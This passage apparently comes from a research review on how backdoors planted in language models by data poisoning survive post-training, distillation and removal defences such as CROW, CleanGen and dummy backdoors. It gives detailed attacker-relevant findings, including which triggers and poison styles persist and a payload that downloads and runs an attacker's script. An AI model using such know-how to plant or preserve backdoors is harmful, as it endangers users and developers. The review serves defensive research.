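Clean DPO then brought ASR close to zero in all four models. In the smallest Qwen model, it was zero even when the attacker had poisoned 4% of the refusals. Clean reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO, a standard algorithm, had the same effect. Unlike the jailbreak of Zhang and colleagues, this backdoor was demonstrably strong before clean training began.

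The paper describes the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, which means it could come back. Part of the evidence is that poisoning two stages worked better than poisoning one. With 0.5% poison in the refusals and 1% in the preference pairs, the attack success rate reached 100%, compared with 92.8% for 1.5% in the preference pairs alone. But the backdoor never went through clean DPO in those runs, because the preference data was poisoned from the start. The poisoned preference data may have protected a backdoor that was still active.

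A three-stage experiment in the same paper is a better test. The researchers poisoned SFT, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model (the model that scores replies). The two poisoned stages made a strong attack on the larger models when DPO was skipped, but with DPO between them, the second attack could not restore the backdoor. This suggests that DPO had removed most of what a later attacker could build on, which counts against the paper's own wording.

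Some trace of the SFT backdoor may still have survived DPO. In another run on the Llama model, the SFT and DPO attackers used different triggers. After DPO, the SFT trigger still lowered the average score that a clean reward model gave the replies, from 1.14 to 0.44, while the DPO trigger lowered it to −5.23. The smaller drop could be a remnant of the SFT backdoor, or the model may have learned from the DPO backdoor to react to added sentences in general.

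### Payload explains more than the training stage does

| Study | Payload | When planted | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | SFT and DPO, mostly irrelevant to the payload | Up to 100% of prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Jailbreak | Pretraining | SFT and DPO, including refusals | No measurable loss of safety |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | Resumed pretraining | 2,000 examples contradicting the payload | ASR near 0% |
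| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | Fine-tuning | 100 examples contradicting the payload | ASR below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues | Jailbreak | Fine-tuning | 100,000 harmless examples | ASR near 0% |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Jailbreak | SFT | DPO on safety preferences | ASR near 0% |

Most of the differences in this table can be explained by whether the clean data contradicts the payload. Zhang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and the sequential-poisoning study all took their safety preferences from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two replies. DPO on these preferences left the gibberish backdoor working and hardly affected Hu and colleagues' malicious command, but it switched off the jailbreak that the sequential-poisoning study had planted. Preferences about harmful requests bear directly on jailbreaks and have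 little to do with random characters or shell commands.

The contrast with the malicious command is not perfect. The sequential-poisoning study used a DPO learning rate five times as high as Hu and colleagues did, and stronger training would erode any backdoor more. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful requests in their jailbreak poison from HH-RLHF, the same source as the safety data, so the safety data may have contained some of the same requests with the opposite reply. Any overlap probably made this backdoor easier to erase than one built on unusual requests, though a real attacker could not count on avoiding it.

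A backdoor can also fade without training examples that contradict it. For the jailbreak in the fifth row, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on poisoned data, then on harmless data. The harmless data contained no refusals of harmful requests, yet ASR eventually fell almost to zero. This took up to 100,000 examples, about a thousand times as many as the contradictory examples that produced most of the drop in GPT-3.5-turbo. The models and payloads differ, so the ratio only roughly indicates how much faster contradictory examples work.

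The stage at which a backdoor is planted seems to matter less than whether post-training addresses its payload. Clean preference training doesn't clearly separate SFT backdoors from pretraining ones, because jailbreaks planted at both stages failed and the backdoors that survived had payloads that safety data doesn't address. Stage may still matter for payloads that nobody trains against. Gibberish planted in pretraining lasted, while the credential-stealing command that Zhan and colleagues planted by fine-tuning fell to 20% or less after clean SFT. But their clean data showed software agents issuing normal commands in the same situations where the backdoor would issue a malicious one, so it still contradicted the payload, though more mildly than safety data contradicts a jailbreak. An experiment that planted one payload at both stages and then applied identical post-training would show whether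 stage matters.

### Does the string itself matter?

None of these studies set out to compare fixed strings with each other, but there is some evidence that longer triggers survive better. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which jailbreak backdoors with short triggers almost stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, while those with longer triggers kept a high ASR through several rounds. The proposed explanation is that a short trigger barely changes how the model represents a harmful request internally, so a model that learns to refuse the request without the trigger also learns to refuse it with the trigger. A long trigger changes the representation more, so less of the refusal training carries over.

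A later replication found a much smaller benefit from long triggers. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that safety training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model cut ASR from 95% to 0% for a conventional jailbreak backdoor and from 97% to 14% for one with a long trigger. The two backdoors came from different earlier attacks, so trigger length may not be the only difference between them. Even if length explains the whole gap, the long-trigger backdoor kept only about a seventh of its original success rate, and a long, odd string is easier for a person to notice.

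### The number of weights and the size of the model

Souly and colleagues offer another reason their GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor was easy to weaken. OpenAI's fine-tuning service very likely uses LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If so, the backdoor was stored in relatively few weights, and later training through the same service could easily overwrite it.

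The number of trained weights can't be the general explanation. Contradictory examples reduced ASR even further in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where resumed pretraining changed all the weights. The sequential-poisoning study also trained every weight during SFT, and clean DPO still switched off the backdoor. The later training didn't need to change every weight either, since the PPO runs used LoRA and also brought ASR close to zero. None of these experiments varied the number of trained weights alone, so it could still have a smaller effect.

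Model size may affect whether a backdoor survives, but the evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that backdoors planted by fine-tuning can outlast safety training, particularly in larger models. Their own results are compatible with this, since some of the backdoor remained in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost none in the much smaller open model. But clean DPO worked equally well in models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for the prompt-repeating payload.

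These size ranges are narrow, and their upper ends are low. The largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained had 13 billion parameters and received no post-training, and the largest model in which these studies followed a pretraining backdoor through SFT and DPO had 7 billion. A larger model might keep a jailbreak that a small one loses, because it can learn to refuse a request in general while treating the triggered request as a separate case. Zhang and colleagues' results make this a real possibility. Their jailbroken models gave incoherent replies but still distinguished triggered requests from ordinary ones after safety training, and a more capable model might have replied coherently.

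## Does a trigger made of ordinary text survive better than a rare string?

Hu and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger with the same training, from pretraining to a finished command-line agent. After all the clean post-training, an ordinary-looking file path still produced the payload on 92.7% of test prompts in their largest model, compared with 10.5% for a rare string, with 32 attempts at each prompt. Much of that gap may come from the prompts rather than the triggers, and we can learn little from it about triggers that are common in the developer's own data.

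### Two triggers in one pipeline

The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then post-trained the models on clean data. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker could rewrite the script at any time without changing the model. The trigger was either a row of obscure punctuation marks or a file path containing the word "anthropic".

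| Model size | Trigger | Final Pass@32, mean of three runs | Range over the runs | Final Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | File path | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.6B | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | File path | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 1.7B | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| 4B | File path | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| 4B | Rare string | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

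At 4 billion parameters, the highest rare-string run ended at 20.0% and the lowest file-path run at 87.9%, so variation between random seeds is unlikely to explain the gap. The ranges are also separate at 1.7 billion parameters, but they overlap in the smallest models.

These final success rates do not measure persistence, because it is hard to establish how strong each backdoor was before post-training. The tests used the finished agent's chat format, which a base model has not yet learned. Before SFT, the 4-billion-parameter models scored 0.4% on average with the rare string and 30.2% with the path, with individual path runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The backdoor mostly appeared during SFT, as the models learned the format.

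In the largest models, the path's ASR went from 92.0% after SFT to 92.7% at the end, while the rare string's fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. Across the three sizes, the rare string lost between a fifth and two fifths of its ASR in the two stages after SFT, while the path lost at most a tenth. This is weak evidence that the path persists better, since there were only three runs per size. Most of the gap already existed when SFT ended, and the published figures don't show whether SFT had erased most of the rare-string backdoor or pretraining had never planted it firmly.

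### What the models learned to recognise

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 982 file paths that appeared in no poison document. After SFT, the largest models scored 92.0% on these paths and 92.2% on paths taken from the poison. The models had evidently learned a general pattern instead of memorising a list, so an attacker would not need to know how the victim's folders are arranged.

It is unclear how general the pattern is. On 300 ordinary command-line requests, none of the post-trained models produced the payload. The researchers also tested the rare-string models on their own test prompts after removing the trigger or replacing it with a neutral identifier, and the false trigger rate was at most 0.06%. They report no equivalent test for the path trigger, such as the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. The path-trigger models may have learned to react to the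 word "anthropic", or partly to setup requests that mention any unfamiliar path. In the latter case, the backdoor would fire for many more users than the attacker intended, and somebody would probably notice.

### Why the gap may not come from the trigger

Hu and colleagues tested the path in setup requests and the rare string in unrelated jobs, which could explain much of the gap. One published setup request asks the agent to start a group of storage servers from a file at a given path "using the remote setup script". The payload, which downloads a script and runs it, is close to what that user wants. In a job such as checking which files have changed in the last two days, the payload has to replace a completely different command.

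Unpoisoned models scored zero on both sets of prompts. An output counted as a success only if it contained the attacker's web address, which a model could learn only from the poisoned data. This control shows that the poison caused the behaviour, but not whether the two sets of prompts were equally likely to lead an agent to download and run a script from any address.

The position of the rare string is a less serious problem than the type of task. In the main test, the string appeared in surrounding material, such as a quoted chat message, while the path was part of the user's own request. When Hu and colleagues inserted the string at a random point in the request instead, the final rate in the largest models was 12.5%, close to the 10.5% in the main test.

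The triggers also differ in ways unrelated to how common they are. The path trigger is a family of strings, so the models saw it in many forms, while the rare string was always the same. A file path also fits naturally into a document about setting up software, but a row of odd punctuation marks is out of place there and may be harder for a model to connect with the rest of the text.

As far as anyone can tell, the path was rare in the clean data, as was the other trigger. The researchers invented all the paths for the experiment, and paths like them would hardly ever appear in web text or in a public fine-tuning set.

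Testing the rare string in setup requests and the path in unrelated jobs would separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the task. If the rare string rose to about 90% in setup requests, the trigger's design would hardly matter. If it stayed near 10%, the path itself would have an advantage, though it would still be unclear whether this came from its meaning or its variety.

### Does the threat grow with model size?

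Average ASR rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through post-training, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so the comparison across sizes is cleaner than the one between triggers.

Extending the trend from 4 billion parameters to models hundreds of times larger is a reasonable guess, but the paper's supplementary runs give some reason for caution. In a single run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poison documents ended at 20.8% with the rare string. A 4-billion-parameter model that saw the same number of poison documents among 100 billion tokens ended at 0.8%. The smaller model had a higher share of poison, so the comparison does not isolate the effect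 of size. But 20.8% is about five times the average for the main 1.7-billion-parameter runs, which had roughly ten times as many poison documents. Evidently, chance or something about the length of training can matter as much as a doubling in size.

Hu and colleagues found that the path had an advantage only with large amounts of poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the path ended at 0.0% in both the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, and with 250, neither trigger worked at any size tested.

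### Stating the rule or demonstrating it

All the results so far come from poisoned documents that stated the rule in prose. They resembled ordinary technical writing, such as manuals and forum answers, and mentioned in passing what should happen when the trigger is present. Hu and colleagues compared them with poison that demonstrated the rule in invented conversations, where a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload.

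The difference between stating the rule in the poison and demonstrating it was as large as the difference between triggers. In the 4-billion-parameter models, the file path ended at 92.7% when the poison stated the rule and at 3.2% when the poison demonstrated it. The rare string ended at 10.5% and 0.0%, respectively. A rare string with a stated rule did better than a file path with a demonstrated one, so a comparison of triggers means little unless both use the same style of poison.

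Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations and stated rules teach different things. A demonstration teaches a pattern of response, in which a given input gets a given reply. Clean post-training consists largely of conversations, so it trains the same kind of pattern and may overwrite it. A stated rule may instead teach something like a belief about what a situation requires. Clean conversations teach the agent how to use its tools but don't correct a false belief about one company's folders. The agent can then act on that belief in a chat format that never appeared in the poisoned data.

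Research on false facts makes this plausible. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The models used such claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also kept asserting most of the claims when told they had just learned something false, or when another model argued against the claims. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, were much more fragile.

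That last result might help explain the gap between the triggers. A company could plausibly keep a setup script for its own folders, but a row of punctuation marks is a much less plausible reason to download something. But Slocum and colleagues didn't study triggers or put their models through later post-training, so the connection is speculative.

The demonstrations may also have failed for more mundane reasons. The invented conversations used 32 public chat formats but not the finished agent's, and the models may not have carried the behaviour over to that format. The documents stating the rules were also more varied, with 50 writing styles compared with 20 for the conversations. Slocum and colleagues found that variety among documents greatly helped an implanted fact generalise.

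Demonstrations can produce a lasting backdoor when the payload is easy. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor came from imitation chats and survived SFT and DPO almost intact. In Hu and colleagues' largest models, the demonstrated path was already down to 3.3% when SFT ended, and later stages barely changed it. SFT may have overwritten the backdoor, or the backdoor may never have worked in the new format. Asking the poisoned models what the path is for could help show whether they hold the belief, but the paper reports no such test.

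### When clean data contains the trigger

The two-weight model predicts that a backdoor erodes much faster when clean data contains its trigger. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) and *Fine-mixing* (2022) make similar arguments about smaller language models.

Shen and colleagues expected to confirm this, but their results did not. They planted nine backdoors in one small text classifier, with trigger words of very different frequencies, and then fine-tuned it on 8,000 product reviews. The word "the" appeared 40,124 times in those reviews and "useful" 128 times. Yet after fine-tuning, it took an average of only 1.72 extra copies of "the" to flip the classifier's answer, compared with 3.46 of "useful". The seven words in between showed no clear relationship between frequency and survival.

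A word's relevance to the task seemed to matter more. When the triggers included opinion words, the classifier needed 14.8 copies of "bad" and 8.4 of "great", compared with two to about four copies of neutral words such as "can" and "one". Fine-tuning on reviews should change how a model handles "bad" much more than how it handles "the". "Disappointed" was an exception, needing only 2.58 copies.

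A trigger made from a common word can still be rare. Shen and colleagues found that a few uses of "the" in a normal sentence did not set off the backdoor. It fired only once the count passed some threshold, so the effective trigger was an unusually high number of copies of "the", which ordinary reviews would seldom contain.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of having the trigger in clean data. The researchers planted backdoors in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each backdoor had a trigger of three unusual words, and the payloads included switching to French and writing in capitals. The researchers then continued training on 20 batches of web text, about 84 million tokens. When the text didn't contain the triggers, the backdoors worked as before. When the researchers inserted one trigger into 1% of the samples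 and left the text that followed unchanged, the model learned to ignore that trigger within the same 20 batches.

Those samples act as ordinary data would if it happened to contain the trigger. The run was short, and Souly and colleagues saw backdoors fade slowly over billions of clean tokens, so leaving the trigger out of the data doesn't protect a backdoor indefinitely. Still, a small change in the data made a large difference. Ordinary text is likely to make a durable trigger only if it is missing from the developer's data or appears there in situations that have little to do with the payload. A polite phrase that appears in thousands of training conversations probably wouldn't last.

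### Distillation reverses the effect of frequency

In the experiments above, the clean data shows how a model without a backdoor would continue a text. In distillation, a developer instead trains a small model, the student, to imitate the output of a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher has a backdoor, clean prompts that contain its trigger words can pass the backdoor to the student instead of correcting it.

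Two common methods are to train the student on text the teacher has written and to train it to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. The second method, called logit distillation, reveals far more about the teacher because it also shows how likely the teacher was to give other answers.

Suppose that the French-answering model is the teacher, and that its trigger is now a combination of three common words. In a simplified version, the probability of a French answer is

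$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -12 + 5n,$$

where $n$ is the number of trigger words in the prompt. With all three words, the teacher answers in French 95% of the time. With only one, the probability is 0.09%, and with none it is 0.0006%. Anyone reading the teacher's answers to prompts with a single trigger word would find one in French about every 1,100 prompts.

A student that matches probabilities gets the signal from every such prompt. It learns that each word makes a French answer nearly 150 times more likely, even though the answer it reads is in English. If the student learns this separately for all three words, the effects add up, and it too will answer in French 95% of the time when the words appear together, even if it never saw them together in training. The student can't learn a rare string this way, because no prompt contains any part of it. Real models don't add effects this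 neatly, but the example shows how a clean-looking dataset could pass on a backdoor.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. They took six backdoored models from earlier work that were trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The triggers were mostly odd words or fixed phrases. They used each model as a teacher for a clean Llama 2 7B model, on a public set of everyday instructions, only about 1% of which contained the trigger words. The teachers' ASR ranged from 10.3% to 93.3%. No student's ASR exceeded 5.7%, and the students' rates were close to those without the trigger.

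They then built a teacher whose trigger was three words that are each common in the instructions but seldom occur together. With the same student model, instructions and payload, the student reached an ASR of 25.3%, with a false trigger rate of 5.1%. The comparison slightly favors the new trigger, because its teacher had an ASR of 96.3%, while five of the six older teachers had less than 40% and so had a weaker backdoor to pass on. But the sixth, triggered by a single odd word, had an ASR of 93.3%, and its student reached only 2.0%.

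A payload that switched the answer to French transferred better. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 student, it reached 62.8%, with a false trigger rate of 1.9%. Jailbreaks depended less on the trigger. One Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 45.3% when it was absent. Distillation had mainly damaged that student's safety training, and the trigger added a comparatively small effect.

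To check that word frequency was responsible, De Muri and colleagues removed every instruction that contained any of the trigger words, then put them back in stages. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more instructions. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the words, as the simplified model predicts. Restoring instructions also gave the student more data, which may account for a little of the increase.

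The attacker has to guess roughly what data the developer will use. When De Muri and colleagues chose trigger words to suit the everyday instructions but distilled on real user conversations, the French backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 62.8% to 13.4%. When they distilled on programming instructions, where some of the same words are frequent, it fell only to 50.2%.

### A direct comparison of common words and rare ones

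*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-matched comparison. Each teacher had one of four triggers: three common words, one rare invented word, or one of two five-digit numbers. The payload was always a refusal, and every teacher refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts. The students learned to match the teachers' probabilities on 3,000 ordinary questions.

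| Student | Three common words | Rare word | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6B | 19.0% | 11.0% | 6.5% and 7.0% |
| Qwen, 1.7B | 69.0% | 16.5% | 10.5% and 17.0% |
| Gemma, 2B | 56.5% | 17.0% | 27.0% and 22.5% |
| Gemma, 4B | 85.5% | 41.5% | 44.0% and 46.0% |

The common-word trigger transferred best in every student. In a further test, the researchers replaced the questions with prompts about number sequences, which rarely used the common words. In the larger Gemma student, the common-word trigger then dropped to 2.0%, while the two numeric triggers reached 35.0% and 16.0%. The Qwen results were less clear, but the Gemma reversal suggests that a trigger transfers well when it resembles the distillation data, regardless of how common it is in the language overall.

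Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the rare word still reached 41.5% in one student, even though ordinary questions are very unlikely to contain it. Refusing may be an unusually easy payload to pass on, since all these models could already refuse. The rare word also did better in students that were the same size as their teacher and had started from the same weights. Mansurov and colleagues cite earlier evidence that hidden traits pass between models only when the models share a base model. Most of their results come from a single training run, so the smaller differences in the table deserve little weight.

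Training a student on the teacher's written answers is much less risky. Triggered refusals in those students averaged 1.7%, slightly below the 2.2% in models that had never learned from a backdoored teacher, and the choice of trigger made no real difference. The answers didn't contain the payload often enough for a student to learn it.

The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence. Where the backdoor transferred, the students refused in their own words and never reproduced that sentence. A payload that doesn't depend on exact wording, such as a refusal or a change of language, can survive this change. The download command in Hu and colleagues' experiment works only with the attacker's exact web address, so it might not survive distillation even if the student inherited a tendency to download something.

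## How do topic, style and syntax triggers fare against removal methods?

Published tests don't show that triggers spread over a whole passage, such as a topic or a style, are generally harder to remove than those tied to a few tokens, though researchers often expect them to be. Some topic and style backdoors withstood defences that removed other backdoors, but one style backdoor almost vanished after fine-tuning on 128 clean examples. The payload and the trigger's frequency in clean data explain many of these results at least as well as how spread out the trigger is.

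Most of the tests involve active removal, in which a defender who suspects a backdoor applies a method designed to remove it, usually without knowing the trigger. Ordinary safety training and other post-training are not designed to remove backdoors. A backdoor that resists one may not resist the other, so the two kinds of evidence should be considered separately.

### Why spreading the trigger might matter

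*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* offers two hypotheses. The first is that a model may give a trigger token unusually high attention, and training on that token may mostly change the weights that process it, so a defender could undo the backdoor with a small, local change. The second is that a topic backdoor may involve many more weights because a topic has no single token to attend to, so removing it may damage more of the model's general ability.

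For example, suppose the French-answering model's trigger is now old-fashioned prose, which it recognises by six cues, such as archaic pronouns and inverted word order. Each cue adds 0.5 to the score $z$, so all six add 3, as much as the marker did, and the model answers in French 73% of the time. A defence that deletes the marker's weight in the original model lowers that rate to 12%, while one that deletes a single cue's weight in the new model lowers it only to 62%.

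But ordinary text is much more likely to contain some of the cues than to contain the marker. Take a clean English example with three of the six cues. Before training on it, the model would answer in French 38% of the time, and the correction lowers the weights of all three cues as well as $b$. The inner product with the backdoor gradient is

$$4 \times 0.38 \times (-0.27) \approx -0.41,$$

compared with −0.032 for an example with no cues. Each such example therefore does about thirteen times as much damage to the backdoor. Spreading out a trigger protects it from a defence that targets a few weights, but exposes it to clean data that resembles it.

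### Topic triggers against CROW and CleanGen

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* provides the most direct comparison, with more than 1,000 evaluations. The researchers tried to make Llama 2 chat models slant their answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Three of the five attacks used the topic itself as the trigger. The other two were meant to slant the answer only if the prompt also contained certain words, such as "truck" or "honestly". One of these, EmbedX, adjusts the model's internal representations of the trigger words, and the other uses a composite trigger. The attacker was the model's builder, who could poison from 5% to 100% of the fine-tuning data.

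They then applied two defences. The first, CROW, relies on the observation that a model's internal state normally changes smoothly from one layer to the next, while a triggered input causes unusual jumps. The defender disturbs the numerical representation of some clean inputs slightly, then fine-tunes the model to keep its layers consistent despite the disturbance. In simplified form, the training loss is

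$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N-1}\big(1-\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1})\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$ is the usual loss on clean text, $N$ is the number of layers and $h_\ell$ is the internal state after layer $\ell$. The cosine is 1 when two neighbouring states point the same way, so the second term penalises jumps. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much consistency counts relative to good answers.

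CleanGen leaves the model's weights alone and intervenes while it writes. For each token $y_t$ that the suspect model proposes, the defender computes

$$s_t = \frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)},$$

the token's probability under the suspect model divided by its probability under a reference model. If the ratio is too high, the reference model's token replaces the proposed one. Suppose the French-answering model sees its marker and gives "Il" a probability of 90% as the first word, while a clean model gives it 0.01%. The ratio is 9,000, so the clean model supplies an English word instead. The trigger never enters the calculation, so its design should matter little. What matters is how far the payload departs from what the reference model would write.

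The researchers used GPT-5-nano, another language model, to score each answer's negativity from 0 to 1. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The original Llama 2 model scored 0.13 for negativity and 46% on MMLU. The table below gives averages for the 7-billion-parameter model over the three topics and four poisoning rates.

| Attack | Negativity, no defence | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU before and after CROW |
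|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, answers written by GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 46% → 40% |
| Topic, SFT on Llama's own answers | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 43% → 32% |
| Topic, DPO on Llama's own answers | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 36% → 29% |
| Trigger words, composite | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 44% → 40% |
| Trigger words, EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 43% → 38% |

Under CROW, the bias from two of the three topic attacks fell almost to the original model's level. EmbedX, which relies on trigger words, kept about two-thirds of its added negativity, a larger share than either of them. The topic attacks still kept more of their bias on average, but only because of the third attack, which used GPT-4's answers.

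The contrast is clearest when the trigger topic was OpenAI and all the fine-tuning data was poisoned. The score for the attack that used Llama's own answers in SFT fell from 0.58 to 0.10 after CROW, while the score for the GPT-4 attack rose from 0.49 to 0.58. Since both attacks shared this trigger, the topic can't be why only one survived.

The researchers suggest that GPT-4's better answers made that attack more effective. This is plausible, but they also ran the attack with its original developers' code and settings, so the amount or type of training may have contributed. Results from a 13-billion-parameter model add to the doubt about topic triggers. The researchers tested only the composite trigger and the SFT topic attack on that model, and CROW brought both close to the original score.

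There is somewhat better evidence that removing a topic backdoor reduces general ability more than removing other backdoors does. CROW lowered MMLU by 6 to 11 percentage points in models with topic backdoors and by 4 or 5 in the other models. In a variant of the GPT-4 attack, whose training answers contained a normal reply followed by a slanted one, MMLU fell by 13 points, from 46% to 33%. But the results don't include an MMLU score for a clean model treated with CROW, so the treatment may cause some of the loss even without a backdoor.

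CleanGen worked about equally well against all five attacks and left MMLU scores between 45% and 47%. The test conditions were ideal, because the reference model was the same Llama 2 model before anyone had planted a backdoor in it. If a defender has to use a different model as the reference, the two models will disagree more often for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. CleanGen also requires both models in memory whenever the suspect model is in use.

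Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about triggers in general. It did not measure how the models answered questions about other topics. A model fine-tuned only on hostile answers might have become hostile about everything, in which case the topic would not be working as a trigger. The payload also had to be negative. Attempts to make the models more positive barely worked with any trigger, with a best score of 0.10 against the original 0.13, probably because Llama 2 was already positive about these topics.

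### Clean fine-tuning gives opposite results for style and syntax

Two other studies fine-tuned models on clean data as a simple baseline for their own defences, so their results are the closest available to a test of ordinary post-training. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model containing jailbreak backdoors to refuse harmful requests. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) planted backdoors that made Llama 2 7B answer rudely, then fine-tuned it on 128 clean instructions with normal answers.

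| Study | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% |
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | Syntax: a question that opens with a word such as "how" or "when" | 77.8% | 24.2% |
| Kim and Lee | Rare token | 83.5% | 80.3% |
| Kim and Lee | Fixed sentence about a film | 96.3% | 91.3% |
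| Kim and Lee | Style: the request as GPT-4o would reword it | 83.5% | 1.8% |
| Kim and Lee | Syntax: a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause | 96.3% | 94.5% |

In the first study, the style trigger survived and the syntax trigger mostly didn't. The second study found the reverse, with the syntax trigger surviving and the style trigger almost disappearing, so no general rule about style or syntax triggers can explain both results.

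Some triggers may survive removal better than others because they are less common in ordinary requests. People often phrase harmful requests as questions beginning with "how", so a set of refusals probably contains many examples of that syntax trigger, which contradict the backdoor. Few people begin instructions with a subordinate clause, and hardly anyone writes them in Shakespeare's style. GPT-4o's rewording, by contrast, is plain modern English, much like the machine-written instructions in Kim and Lee's clean data. Neither study tested this explanation, but it matches the prediction that a common trigger erodes faster.

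Kim and Lee's GPT-4o style backdoor probably fired on many ordinary requests because they resembled its trigger. Without a backdoor, their Llama 2 model handled 57.8% of ordinary instructions correctly. With the style trigger, accuracy fell to 42.2% when the payload was a rude answer and to 16.5% when it was a refusal. Refusal models with the other three triggers still scored 45% or more. Clean fine-tuning would correct the style backdoor's misfires, although with the refusal payload it reduced the attack success rate only from 87.0% to 50.5%.

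The Shakespearean trigger's persistence may come partly from a general weakness in the model's refusals rather than from the backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* also reports results for harmful requests that a small model had rewritten in the style of the Bible. Between 72% and 86% of these requests got past the refusals of each of nine models, none of which had yet been trained on that style. Six of the nine had no style backdoor of any kind. The rewriting may have obscured the requests' meaning, or the odd style may have lain outside the models' safety training. If Shakespearean prose has a similar effect, some of its 87.9% comes from this weakness, and removing the backdoor wouldn't fix it.

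### Removing a backdoor with another backdoor

Several newer methods don't require identifying the trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same payload as the suspected one. The defender then trains the model to refuse when the known trigger is present, hoping this also disables the unknown backdoor.

The method depends on different triggers having similar effects inside the model. To check this, the researchers recorded how each trigger $t$ changed the model's activations at every layer:

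$$\Delta h_\ell(x,t) = h_\ell(x_t) - h_\ell(x),$$

where $x_t$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger applied. They averaged these changes over 50 prompts and compared their directions. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two styles, and still 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types. A token and a style look nothing alike on the page, but both have to switch the model from refusing to complying.

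| Method, applied to Llama 3.1 8B | Random string | Style | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

CROW was weak against all three triggers here, including the random string, so its failure against the style trigger is little evidence about style triggers in particular. BEEAR looks for a disturbance in a middle layer that makes the model start complying, then trains the model to answer safely despite it. It left the style backdoor far stronger than the other two. But when used against the random string, it also cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10.

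The dummy backdoor removed most of each backdoor's effect. The style trigger also had the highest remaining attack success rate (ASR) in the Qwen and Mistral models, at 3.0% and 1.0%, but with 99 test prompts, its lead was only one or two prompts. The defence also worked when the dummy trigger was a style or a sentence pattern.

The dummy-backdoor method stopped working when the two backdoors had different payloads. A dummy backdoor that added an insult to ordinary answers hardly weakened an unknown jailbreak backdoor, even though both triggers were strings. The defender therefore has to guess what the attacker wanted the model to do. Jailbreaking is a reasonable guess because it is a common concern, but a payload such as a slant on one company is much harder to guess.

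Kim and Lee's method removes that requirement. The defender adds four rare tokens to the training data, each paired with a nonsense word sequence, so the model learns the attacker's backdoor and the defender's in the same training run. A second round of training on 128 clean instructions then makes the normal answer more likely than the nonsense when one of the four tokens is present. Afterwards, the attack success rate never exceeded 3.7% across four triggers, two payloads and their two largest models.

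The training that removes the decoy may explain why nonsense worked as a stand-in for rudeness but an insult failed as a stand-in for a jailbreak. Kim and Lee train the model to answer ordinary instructions normally even when they contain something strange, which contradicts both of their attack payloads. Removing the insult also teaches the model to answer ordinary requests normally, but it doesn't teach the model whether to refuse harmful ones.

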